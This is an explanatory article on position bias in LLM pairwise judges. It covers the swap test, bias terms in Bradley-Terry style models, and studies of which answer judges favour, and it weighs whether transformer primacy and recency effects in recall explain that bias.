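# Do primacy and recency effects in transformers explain position bias in AI judges?

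## How a model judge compares two answers and what position bias means

A pairwise judge is a large language model that receives a question and two answers and reports which answer is better. Developers use such judges because human raters are slow and expensive and no simple program can check the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 human raters, most of them graduate students. On opening questions, GPT-4 and the humans agreed in 85% of the comparisons where neither side called a tie, while pairs of humans agreed in 81%.

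The same study documented position bias, which is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt, regardless of its content. In one example, about business etiquette in Japan, the researchers gave GPT-4 an answer from GPT-3.5 followed by one from the open model Vicuna. GPT-4 chose the first, and its stated reason was that the answer was more detailed and covered "a wider range of topics". When the researchers swapped the two answers, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's and gave almost word for word the same reason.

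A judge has a first-preference if it leans toward the answer shown first, and a second-preference if it leans toward the one shown second. Papers often call these "primacy" and "recency", psychologists' terms for people's better memory of the start and end of a list. In the swap test, as in the etiquette example, the judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes.

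Verdicts of this kind now affect how models are ranked and trained. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks commercial models, gives 15% of the weight in its main index to a test of office work, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Part of the score on that test comes from pairwise comparisons of the analysis and presentation in two submissions, each decided by one of three judges (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash). In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write two answers to a prompt, let a judge label the better one, and trained the model on the labelled pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. They also used the verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an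 answer earns credit for beating a reference answer from the same model.

An order effect does harm in all these uses. A model whose answers always appeared in the favoured position would climb a ranking without giving better answers. Randomizing the order spreads the errors around, but it leaves some labels as noise, and the model in training still learns from them. Xu and colleagues therefore had their judge compare each pair in both orders. They kept a training pair only if the same answer won both times, and for the reward they averaged the two verdicts, so an answer gets 1, ½ or 0. But a judge that always picked the first answer would give every answer ½, so the reward would not distinguish better answers from worse ones.

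### From the prompt to the verdict

Zheng and colleagues wrote a typical judge prompt for MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. It starts by listing criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and tells the judge not to let the order of the answers influence its decision. The user's question follows, then the first answer, labeled Assistant A, and the second, labeled Assistant B. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. All three judges that the researchers tested with this prompt showed a strong position bias, despite the instruction to ignore order.

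In this layout, the first answer is also next to the question, farther from the verdict, and labeled A. A bias toward it might come from any of these.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the probability of each token a judge writes depends on the question, both answers and whatever the judge has already written. If the instructions ask for the letter alone, the verdict is the first token after the prompt, and a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can read off those for A and B. If the judge explains itself first, as in the MT-Bench prompt, the verdict also depends on the explanation. The order of the answers can then affect the explanation before the judge gives a verdict, as in the etiquette example,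 where GPT-4's written comparison already leaned toward the first answer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a stack of layers. The operation that matters most here is attention, through which a token takes in information from other tokens. For token i, a layer computes a score s(i, j) for every token j that it may draw on, and turns the scores into weights:

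weight of j for i = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)), summed over all k ≤ i

The weights are positive and add up to one. Token i then receives the weighted sum of what those tokens hold. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. After the last layer, the numbers at the final token determine the probabilities for the next token, so information about both answers must reach the final token before the judge can give a verdict.

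The condition k ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Tokens in the second answer can therefore attend to the whole first answer, but tokens in the first answer can't attend to the second. With the mask alone, attention scores would depend almost entirely on what the tokens are and very little on their positions. Positional encoding adds each token's position to the computation, and some kinds are designed to give distant tokens less weight.

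### A formula for the bias

Statisticians have a compact way to describe a judge that responds both to quality and to order:

P(first answer wins) = σ(b + g × (quality of first − quality of second))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor g is the judge's sensitivity, or how strongly a difference in quality affects its verdict. The constant b is the position bias, which is positive when the judge favors the first answer and negative when it favors the second.

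Without b, the formula is a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace the term for order to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, fit a separate b and g for every judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a formula of this type over average win rates for ranking models.

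In this example, b = 0.5, g = 1, and one answer is better than the other by 0.3. With the better answer first, the sum inside σ is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the first answer wins with probability 0.69. With the better answer second, the sum is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the first answer still wins with probability 0.55. The first answer is the favourite in both orders, so the verdict flips under the swap test. If the quality gap is 0.8 instead, the sums are 1.3 and −0.3, and the first answer wins with probability 0.79 when it is the better one and 0.43 when it is the worse one. The better answer is now the favourite in both orders. Position outweighs quality when the gap is smaller than b/g, here 0.5. When the gap is larger, the bias still shifts the probabilities but no longer changes the favourite.

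The same judge can therefore flip often on close pairs and hardly ever on clear ones. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a study of 15 judges, found that the quality gap strongly affects how consistent a judge is. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats this finding as a general rule, based on that study. But part of the relation follows from how Shi and colleagues defined the gap. They measured it by the judges' own win rates and counted every flipped pair as a tie, so many flips push a win rate toward one half and the measured gap toward zero.

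The worked example also assumes that the judge always reports its more probable answer. A judge that instead samples its verdict from the probabilities can change its winner after a swap even if it has no position bias. At a gap of 0.3, such a judge changes its winner in about 52% of swap tests with b = 0.5, and in 49% with no bias (b = 0). The flip rate is therefore a poor guide to position bias on close pairs. For this reason, Shi and colleagues gave each judge identical prompts three times to see how consistent its verdicts were before they interpreted what happened after a swap.

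The first-pick rate does better at telling bias from indecision. It is the share of verdicts that go to the answer shown first when both orders are equally common, and it follows from a judge's accuracy in each order. Suppose there are no ties, and the judge is right with probability a when the better answer comes first and with probability c when it comes second. In the first case it picks the first answer with probability a. In the second it picks the first answer only when it is wrong, which has probability 1 − c. Each case makes up half of the prompts, so

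first-pick rate = (a + 1 − c) / 2

For the randomly drawing judge with b = 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, a is 0.69 and c is 0.45, so the first-pick rate is 0.62. For the same judge without bias, a and c are equal and the rate is exactly one half. The rate exceeds one half by (a − c)/2, so it depends only on the difference between the two accuracies. A judge that is right 95% of the time in both orders therefore has the same first-pick rate as one that tosses a coin. The formula assumes that both orders are equally common. If the better answer stood first in most prompts, even a perfect judge would pick the first answer most of the time.

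When a judge gives probabilities, position bias can be seen without counting verdicts. For an unbiased judge, the chance that X wins when X comes first and the chance that Y wins when Y comes first add up to one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that model judges' probabilities can break this rule. In the worked example with a gap of 0.3, they add up to 1.24. The usual remedy is to average each answer's chance of winning over the two orders.

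Averaging cancels the tilt, but Liu and colleagues show that it also lowers the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality. Let D be the share of first picks minus the share of second picks when the two answers are equally good. Near equal quality, the averaged verdicts behave as if the judge's sensitivity were g × (1 − D²). With b = 0.5, D is 0.24 and the loss is only 6%. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, and its apparent sensitivity falls to 36% of the true value. When the researchers refitted 15 judges on fresh questions with and without the position term, the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. They left out three more judges, whose fitted sensitivities of zero gave no usable ratio. Omitting the position term can also change rankings. Among six models on MT-Bench, the fit without the term put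 claude-v1 first, while the fit with it put GPT-4 first, as human voters did.

Position bias is easier to isolate than most other biases because an experimenter can swap two answers and keep everything else the same. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), comparisons can determine the position term but cannot separate an answer's quality from a bias such as the judge's preference for long answers. Determining the position term still requires the right set of comparisons. If the data held only two models, always in the same order, a strong first model would produce the same results as a strong preference for the first position. Asking in both orders removes the ambiguity. Cai and colleagues show that a ring of comparisons can also remove it, even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose model X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. In the formula, the quality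 differences cancel around the ring, leaving only the bias.

b combines every pull toward the first answer, whether it comes from the answer's position, the letter A or the distance from the verdict, so it does not show why a judge has the preference. Using a single value per judge is also a simplification, because Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the preference can change from task to task within one judge.

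### Recall, attention and choice

"Primacy" and "recency" can also describe recall or attention as well as choice, and much loose reasoning about judges comes from mixing up these meanings. Recall by position is how accurately a model can report something depending on where it appeared in the text, which researchers measure by planting a fact at different places and asking for it. Attention by position is how much weight a token, such as the one that produces the verdict, gives to each part of the prompt. Choice by position is how often the judge picks an answer because of its place, and both b and the first-pick rate measure this. Shi and colleagues use "primacy" in this last sense, for a judge that picks the first answer in both orders.

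A judge can attend more to the first answer without remembering it better, and remember it better without preferring it. Better recall of an answer should bring out its faults as well as its merits. Suppose a judge recalls the first answer better, so that g is 1.2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Put answers with more merits than faults above zero on the quality scale and the others below it. Two equally good answers at +1 then give a tilt of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 toward the first, and two equally bad ones at −1 give the same tilt toward the second. So the recall account, at least in this simple form, predicts a lean that reverses when both answers are poor, whereas a constant b always pushes the same way.

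Attention weights are an even weaker guide to the verdict. A large weight on a token means that the model draws a lot of information from it, but that information may count for or against the answer. The weights at the final token can also mislead about where information comes from, because the tokens of the second answer may already contain information from the first. And a judge could recall both answers perfectly, divide its attention evenly between them, and still favor the letter A.

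Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the transformer's left-to-right architecture, and left the question to later work. Primacy and recency effects in recall and attention seem to support the architectural explanation. The question here is whether a judge's choice between two answers follows from how transformers recall and attend to early and late text.

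## Which way judges lean and by how much

In a 2023 swap test, Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of answers meant to differ very little. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, with enough randomness to vary the wording, and showed each judge the two answers in both orders. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favored whichever answer came first on 75% of the questions and whichever came second on none. GPT-3.5 favored the first on 50% and the second on 1%, and GPT-4 favored the first on 30% and the second on 5%. Only GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on more than 60% of the questions.

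All three judges lean the same way, which suggests a shared cause. Zheng and colleagues suspected two causes, and all three judges presumably share one of them, the left-to-right architecture. But the researchers also repeated the test with the two assistants renamed to see whether the judges were following the position or the name. GPT-4's figures hardly moved, and GPT-3.5 still favored the first answer, on 39% of the questions against 6% for the second. Claude-v1, comparing the same answers as before, switched to favoring the second, on 29% of the questions against 11% for the first. The researchers attributed the switch to a bias toward the name "Assistant A".

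When the two answers were identical, the judges always declared a tie, so the order effect needed at least some difference between the texts. With three sample judgments in the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%. Its architecture hadn't changed, though the examples may have changed its behavior in other ways. Zheng and colleagues warn that higher consistency need not mean higher accuracy.

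### How the lean varies from judge to judge

Shi and colleagues ran over 150,000 evaluations with their 15 judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna's answers. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, they compared the output of 10 models with a human baseline.

The study uses three measures. Repetition stability is the average share of a judge's verdicts that match its most common verdict across repeated runs of the same prompt. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders, or one minus the flip rate. Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to +1 for one that always picks the second.

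The published formula for preference fairness looks complicated but comes down to a subtraction. Let p be the number of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer both times, and r the number on which it picks the second both times. The raw score is

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = r − p

Shi and colleagues then rescale it using its lowest and highest possible values. With n pairs and no ties, those are −n and n, so the score is (r − p)/n, and the first-pick rate is (1 − score)/2. For example, a score of 0.2 means the judge picks the first answer 40% of the time.

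Most judges had repetition stability above 0.85, so chance does not explain the flips. On MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro to 0.82 for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4. Eleven of the 15 judges leaned toward the second answer there, some only slightly. Claude-3-Sonnet's score of 0.32 corresponds to picking the first answer 34% of the time. GPT-4o leaned toward the first answer, with a score of −0.12, which corresponds to picking it 56% of the time. The most extreme case was Claude-3-Haiku on DevBench, where its score of 0.75 corresponds to picking the first answer about one time in eight.

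All three judges tested on the benchmark in 2023 favored the first reply, but most judges in the later study favored the second. The two studies used different pairs. Zheng and colleagues compared two replies from one model, while Shi and colleagues compared replies from different models with Vicuna's. Even so, GPT-4's strong preference for the first reply had shrunk to a score of 0.02, and GPT-3.5 had switched to a slight preference for the second, with a score of 0.06.

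Newer judges still show order effects, sometimes larger ones. In a benchmark @LechMazur (2026) announced in April, judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story in both orders. The median judge switched to the other version on 45% of the pairs where it gave a decisive verdict in both orders. GPT-5.4 switched most often, at 66%.

With texts this similar, indecision alone could explain the median flip rate of 45%, but not GPT-5.4's 66%. An unbiased judge that picks story X with probability q changes its winner with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. In the example that the thread shows in full, about a bakery at midnight, GPT-5.4 picked the first story both times. On average across all models, judges picked the first story 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. By contrast, Mistral Large 3 rated the second story higher.

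A low flip rate can be misleading too. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro flipped least, on 20% of pairs, but it gave decisive verdicts in only 55% of cases. According to @LechMazur, DeepSeek V3.2 and ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro had the cleanest results with good coverage.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite lean with different texts. They drew 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Three judges saw each article with two summaries of it, in both orders, and had to reply with only A, B, or C for a tie. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. GPT-4o-mini picked the second summary both times on 273 pairs and the first both times on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second both times on 794 pairs and the first both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to even, picking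 the second both times on 68 pairs and the first both times on 38.

The table sets these counts beside the 2023 results. The percentages are shares of all pairs.

| Judge | Study | Leaned first | Leaned second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Zheng and colleagues | 75% | 0% |
| Claude-v1, assistants renamed | Zheng and colleagues | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Zheng and colleagues | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | Zheng and colleagues | 30% | 5% |
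| GPT-4o-mini | Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 4% | 7% |

Zhang and colleagues also fit a formula much like the one in the previous section, with ties as a third outcome. Their position term raises one answer's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, so b is twice that term. When two summaries are equally good and the judge does not call a tie, GPT-4o-mini (b about −1.1) picks the first with probability 0.24, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (b about −0.2) with probability 0.45, and Claude Haiku 4.5 (b about −4.7) with probability below 0.01.

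All three judges in that experiment leaned the same way, so something in the task or the prompt may favour the second summary in general. But the size of the lean varied widely. On the same pairs and with the same prompt, changing the order changed one judge's verdict on 14% of the pairs and another's on 91%. Any explanation based on a cause that all transformers share has to be consistent with that difference.

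Some of the variation in position bias is related to which company developed the model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, all three Claude 3 models favored the second position on both benchmarks, as Claude Haiku 4.5 later did on SummEval. Two DeepSeek models showed almost no position bias in the two tests from 2026. Models from the same developer probably have similar training data, training methods and design, so this pattern is consistent with either of the causes that Zheng and colleagues proposed.

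### Close pairs, hard pairs and long prompts

If order acted only as a tie-breaker, judges would follow it on close pairs and ignore it on clear ones. Shi and colleagues' results roughly fit this, since every judge tended to be more consistent on both benchmarks when the quality gap was wider. The direction of the lean depended less on the gap. The GPT models had almost no lean on MT-Bench at any gap, while the lean of the Claude and Gemini-pro models faded as the gap widened. There were many exceptions, and part of the link between consistency and the gap arises because the gap was measured from the judges' own verdicts.

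The results differ when difficulty is measured independently of the judge. In *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three human annotators compared pairs of Chinese translations from English and Russian for faithfulness, fluency and style. The researchers called a pair easy if all three annotators agreed and hard if only two did. They then tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

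On the English pairs, the judges agreed with the humans less often when the pair was hard, by 14 percentage points for faithfulness, 12 for fluency and 6.5 for style. Position consistency averaged 66% to 67% and showed no such pattern. For several judges and criteria, it was at least as high on the hard pairs as on the easy ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficulty and position bias are "partly orthogonal", or to some extent separate problems.

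The two findings need not conflict, because a pair that is easy for humans can be close for the judge. For example, three people may all notice a translation error that the model misses. With a fixed b, the formula still predicts more flips when the quality gap is small for the judge. But the FiRE result weakens the idea that position bias disappears once the answers are clearly different to a human reader.

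Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior is harder to reconcile with the tie-breaker idea. Zhang and colleagues paired summaries from 16 systems with one another and sampled from those pairs without selecting close ones. Human raters called only 15% of their comparisons ties, yet the judge's verdict changed with the order on 908 of the 1,000 pairs. Order therefore decided most comparisons, at least for this judge and prompt.

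Gao and colleagues also tested MT-Ranker, a family of classifiers trained to pick the better of two translations. The two larger versions gave the same verdict in both orders on 68.5% and 62.7% of the pairs. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before answering, reached 76.5% when the researchers combined their verdicts on the three criteria. The smallest MT-Ranker scored above 76.5%, so models built for ranking aren't necessarily sensitive to order, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

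Text length matters less than one might expect. Shi and colleagues used stepwise regression, which adds and removes variables to find the ones that improve a prediction enough to include. The length of the question and of the whole prompt did not help predict either position consistency or preference fairness, and the average length of the answers helped slightly with preference fairness only. This is evidence against an explanation based on memory, since a judge should have more trouble recalling a long text than a short one. The evidence is not strong, because nobody varied the length on purpose and the researchers chose their variables after collecting the verdicts. The 2026 story benchmark doesn't show whether length matters either, because @LechMazur had not tried longer stories. However, the summaries in SummEval are short, and they produced the largest lean in the table above.

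### One judge leaning both ways

GPT-4o-mini appears to prefer the first answer in one study from 2026 and the second answer in another. If both results hold, they count against any explanation in which the architecture alone determines the direction of the bias.

Zhang and colleagues found a preference for the second answer, while Yagubyan (2026) found one for the first. Yagubyan's paper, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studies how often a judge changes its verdict when nothing else changes. It covers 29 tasks, from coding to ethics, and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On each task, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini favoured "Response A", which the paper describes as the first-presented answer, in most trials on 21 of the 29 tasks. An unbiased judge would produce a split at least this uneven about 2.4% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini favoured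 "Response A" on 17 of the 29 tasks, which is well within the range of chance.

This result has a serious problem. The study randomized the order of the answers from trial to trial, so "Response A" cannot be both a fixed answer and always the one shown first. The paper's limitations section identifies Response A as the answer written by GPT-4o-mini and Response B as the one written by GPT-4o. On that reading, the 21 of 29 result means that GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer its own answers, and it is little evidence about position.

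The paper's figures make the other reading, that A stands for the place in the prompt, hard to believe. With the order shuffled, a judge that consistently preferred the better answer would answer A in about half of the trials. But GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the majority verdict in only 13% of trials on average, and never on 8 tasks. Under this reading, the judge would have had to choose almost entirely by position, favoring the first on some tasks and the second on others. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of the result and calls for a controlled study with answers from other model families.

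The studies also differ in most other ways. One sampled judgments with randomness on 29 varied tasks, while the other asked for a single letter on 1,000 pairs of news summaries with the randomness turned down. Wording alone can also change verdicts. When Yagubyan replaced the prompt with an equivalent one on ten of the tasks, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

The two GPT-4o-minis may not be the same model. Companies update models without changing the name, and Gao and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024. If the two GPT-4o-minis did differ, the difference was most likely in their training rather than their basic design, although OpenAI publishes too little to be sure. That would be some evidence that the direction of the bias comes from training.

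The case of GPT-4o-mini is weak on its own. Shi and colleagues offer a better comparison because they ran the same judges on two benchmarks. The shifts are small for the two judges they point to, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which favor the second answer on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench. GPT-4 goes from almost no lean (0.02) to a mild one (−0.13), and both of GPT-3.5's scores are close to zero. Gemini-1.0-pro changes more, from a clear preference for the second answer on MT-Bench (0.30) to almost none on DevBench (−0.05). Of the 14 judges with usable results on both benchmarks, 4 changed sign and 10 leaned the same way on both.

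The benchmarks differ in subject and in whether judges could call a tie, though the paper contradicts itself on which one allowed ties. Allowing ties could change the measured lean without changing how a judge reads the answers, because the judge no longer has to pick a winner in close pairs.

Claude-v1, the oldest example, shows the clearest reversal. Zheng and colleagues kept the model and questions the same and changed only the assistants' names. The judge went from favoring the first answer on 60 questions and the second on none to favoring the first on 9 and the second on 23. This is one model on 80 questions, and neither GPT model reversed, but chance is unlikely to explain a shift this large.

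A model's causal mask and positional encoding are the same whatever it reads. If they alone determined which position a judge favors, that position could not change with the assistants' names or with whether the answers are code or essays. The results above are good evidence against this simple architectural explanation. Most of that evidence comes from Claude-v1 and the differences between tasks, and only a little comes from GPT-4o-mini.

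A weaker version of this explanation could still be true. The architecture might push every judge toward one side, while training, labels or the task sometimes push harder the other way. It might also affect how well a judge processes each answer, so the direction of the lean could depend on what the answers contain. In the previous section's simple recall model, for instance, the lean reverses when both answers are bad. The direction also seems to shift with answer quality in some experiments.

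## Better recall of early and late text, and whether it reaches two short answers

When people study a list of words and then try to recall them in any order, they do best on the first few words (primacy) and the last few (recency). A plot of recall against place in the list is U-shaped, and psychologists call it the serial-position curve. A classic explanation is that the early words have had time to enter long-term memory, while the late ones are still in short-term memory when the test begins.

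Transformers have neither kind of store. The causal mask lets each token attend to all earlier ones, so in principle a model can look up a fact equally well at the start, middle or end of a prompt. Many models nevertheless show the same U-shaped curve. The curve might explain a judge's position bias if the judge recalls one of the two answers better than the other.

### The curve in long prompts

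The best-known measurement comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave a model each question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were passages that a search system had retrieved as relevant to the question but that did not contain the answer. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions in the list and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer.

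Accuracy was usually highest when the useful passage came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it saw only the useful passage, and 56.1% when it saw no passages and answered from its training alone. It did worse than that when it saw 20 or 30 passages with the useful one in the middle.

Even in 2023, not every model followed this pattern. The smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, did better only with late passages, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed the full U-shaped curve. In a simpler test, finding one random code among up to 300, Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position.

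Later studies with longer prompts sometimes found no U-shaped curve. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) traced much of the disagreement to what share of the model's context window (the longest input it accepts) the prompt filled. They hid a few related statements, such as who is younger than whom, at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the text filled 6% to 100% of the window.

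When the text filled up to about half the context window, the models did worst on statements in the middle. With longer texts, accuracy on early statements fell to the level of the middle ones or below, while accuracy on late statements held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on late statements and worst on early ones. The recall advantage for early text therefore depends on how much text follows it, at least in these models.

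Veseli and colleagues also asked two questions about each set of statements, one that could be answered from a single statement and one that required combining several. Models got the second question right 46% to 116% more often, in relative terms, when they had also got the first one right. In those cases, accuracy on the second question depended much less on position, and for some models it was nearly the same at every position. Most of the position effect in reasoning came from failures to find the information. This suggests that position should matter little to a judge that can find everything in both answers. But the questions in this experiment had correct answers, whereas a judge often has to weigh merits that can't be looked up.

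Models also differ in whether they recall early or late text better. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 2,000 questions in each of five languages: English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese. Each prompt held one useful passage among 5, 10 or 15. With the plain version of the prompt, Llama's accuracy fell from the first position to the middle and again to the last in every language, so it did not follow a U shape. In Hindi it fell from 72.9% to 67.6% to 64.4%. Qwen did best with late passages in English, German and Hindi, but its differences were smaller. In English it scored 95.2% with the useful passage first and 95.6% with it last.

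The researchers conclude that the model matters more than the language. That seems right for Llama, which preferred early passages in every language tested. Qwen's preference is weaker evidence. Comparing two models also isn't enough to identify which feature of a model determines the direction of its preference. Both are transformers with a causal mask, so the mask alone does not determine whether a model recalls early or late text better.

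### Where the curve comes from

A model's U-shaped recall curve might come from its architecture or from its training. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, argued that it comes from training. He gave GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by some unrelated text and an unfinished sentence about one of the people. The model recalled facts near the start and end of the list better than those in the middle. Janik argued that people write in ways that suit human memory, and that a model trained on their writing picks up the same pattern.

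Part of his evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes. All of them recalled early facts better, but only some recalled late facts better, and the smallest did not. An older version of the family, trained on a different schedule, showed recency more consistently. Its architecture was essentially the same, so training affects at least the recency effect.

A more direct test is to train models from scratch on tasks with known demands. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model on lists of 64 random nouns, in a second paper called *Lost in the Middle*. In the free-recall task, the model had to produce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running-span task, it had to produce only the last one to seven nouns.

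Models trained on running span recalled late nouns better, as the task required. Models trained on free recall remembered almost every noun, but they tended to start with the first one and work forward, as people often do. "Primacy" here describes the order of recall, not its accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on both tasks together, it recalled early and late nouns better than those in the middle. The Llama model trained on both tasks still recalled nearly every noun, but it began from either end of the list.

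Salvatore and colleagues think the U-shaped recall curve is an adaptation to mixed demands. Predicting ordinary text also involves mixed demands, since the next word usually depends on the last few words and sometimes on something much earlier. If they are right, two models with the same architecture can have different curves because they were trained on different data.

Architecture still seems to matter for primacy. The researchers also trained a recurrent network and T5, an encoder-decoder model, on free recall. The recurrent network, which reads a list in order and updates a running summary after each item, recalled the first nouns almost perfectly and usually started with them. T5's encoder reads the whole list without a causal mask, so early tokens can take in information from later ones. T5 recalled nouns about equally well from every position and was about equally likely to start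 with any of them.

This fits the idea that reading strictly from left to right favors early items. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than the attention mask, and other evidence suggests that an encoder does not always prevent position effects. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, another encoder-decoder model, and found that its accuracy differed by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions when the prompt was within its training length of 2,048 tokens. With longer prompts, its accuracy in the middle also fell.

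Reading in order isn't sufficient for primacy either. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to classify whether a number had appeared in a list of random numbers. It was about equally accurate for numbers at every position in the list. The LSTM only had to answer yes or no, whereas the recurrent network in the free-recall experiment had to write out the list, which encourages starting at the top. A judge's task is closer to answering yes or no, so the primacy effect seen in free recall may not carry over.

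### Models without attention, and heads that copy

Structured state-space models offer another check on the architectural explanation because they don't use attention. They compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size and update it with each token. In simplified form, the update is

new state = A × old state + B × new token

where A controls how much of the past survives. If A is below one, the trace of a token shrinks with every later step, so recency is built in. Primacy is more surprising.

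Morita gave S4, an early state-space model, the same task as the LSTM, and it recalled the first numbers in the list best. He left transformers out of the main comparison because they reached perfect accuracy even with the longest lists he could run, so their recall did not vary with position. The lists in this experiment had up to 256 numbers.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) found better recall of early and late facts in Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model of the newer Mamba type, and confirmed the findings on a smaller one. The researchers used lists of 8 to 128 facts such as "Mike likes Sara". Some of the model's internal channels had values of A that stayed close to one, so they kept early information for a long time. When the researchers blocked the first fact from entering these channels, recall of that fact dropped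 sharply. Blocking the same number of random channels had little effect. Random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall at all positions, especially for the latest facts.

The curve was deeper when every fact used the same verb than when the verbs varied. That may matter for judges, because two answers to one question often repeat each other's wording.

Transformers recall earlier text partly through induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that came after it. If a prompt contains "Paul has a guitar" and later "Paul has a", such a head helps the model continue with "guitar". In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompts of random tokens in which one token appeared several times, each time with a different token after it. They measured which of these following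 tokens the model expected after the last repeat. They averaged over 5,000 random prompts, which removed the influence of particular words.

All seven models, four transformers and three with state-space or recurrent designs, favored tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the repeated token, but not the same occurrences. Mistral-7B tended to favor late ones and Falcon Mamba early ones, while Gemma-2-9B shifted from the middle to the end as the number of repeats grew. No pattern consistently separated the transformers from the other models.

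The researchers then switched off the 1, 10, 50 or 100 strongest induction heads in each transformer and compared the result with switching off the same number of random heads. Switching off the induction heads had a larger effect in 13 of 16 comparisons. The exceptions were small, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the largest effect. In the state-space models, switching off the 5% or 10% of channels most involved in copying also did more damage than switching off random ones.

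These heads explain how a model finds and repeats earlier text, but not why it prefers early or late text. Switching them off weakened copying in general, and this result doesn't show how much a judge depends on them. A judge that quotes an answer in its explanation has to copy, but one that replies with a single letter doesn't have to repeat anything from either answer.

### What the curve predicts for two answers and for three

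If each answer is 300 tokens long and the instructions and question take up another 300, the judge's prompt is about 900 tokens. That is 11% of an 8,000-token window and less than 1% of a 128,000-token window. The shortest prompts that Veseli and colleagues gave to models with the larger window were about 7,700 tokens long. In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B answered at least 98% of simple lookup questions correctly when no irrelevant text surrounded the statements. If a judge recalls text that well, its recall can differ only slightly between the two answers. Guo and Vosoughi (2025), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, also report that position effects tend to shrink as a model's accuracy rises.

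Even a short prompt can produce a U-shaped recall curve. Janik's 20 facts take up only about a hundred tokens. But that list had many similar items in its middle, and a pair of answers has no middle item. Janik found that recall of the first two or three facts and the last one or two barely changed with the length of the list. If that held for two answers, both would benefit, one from being first and the other from being last.

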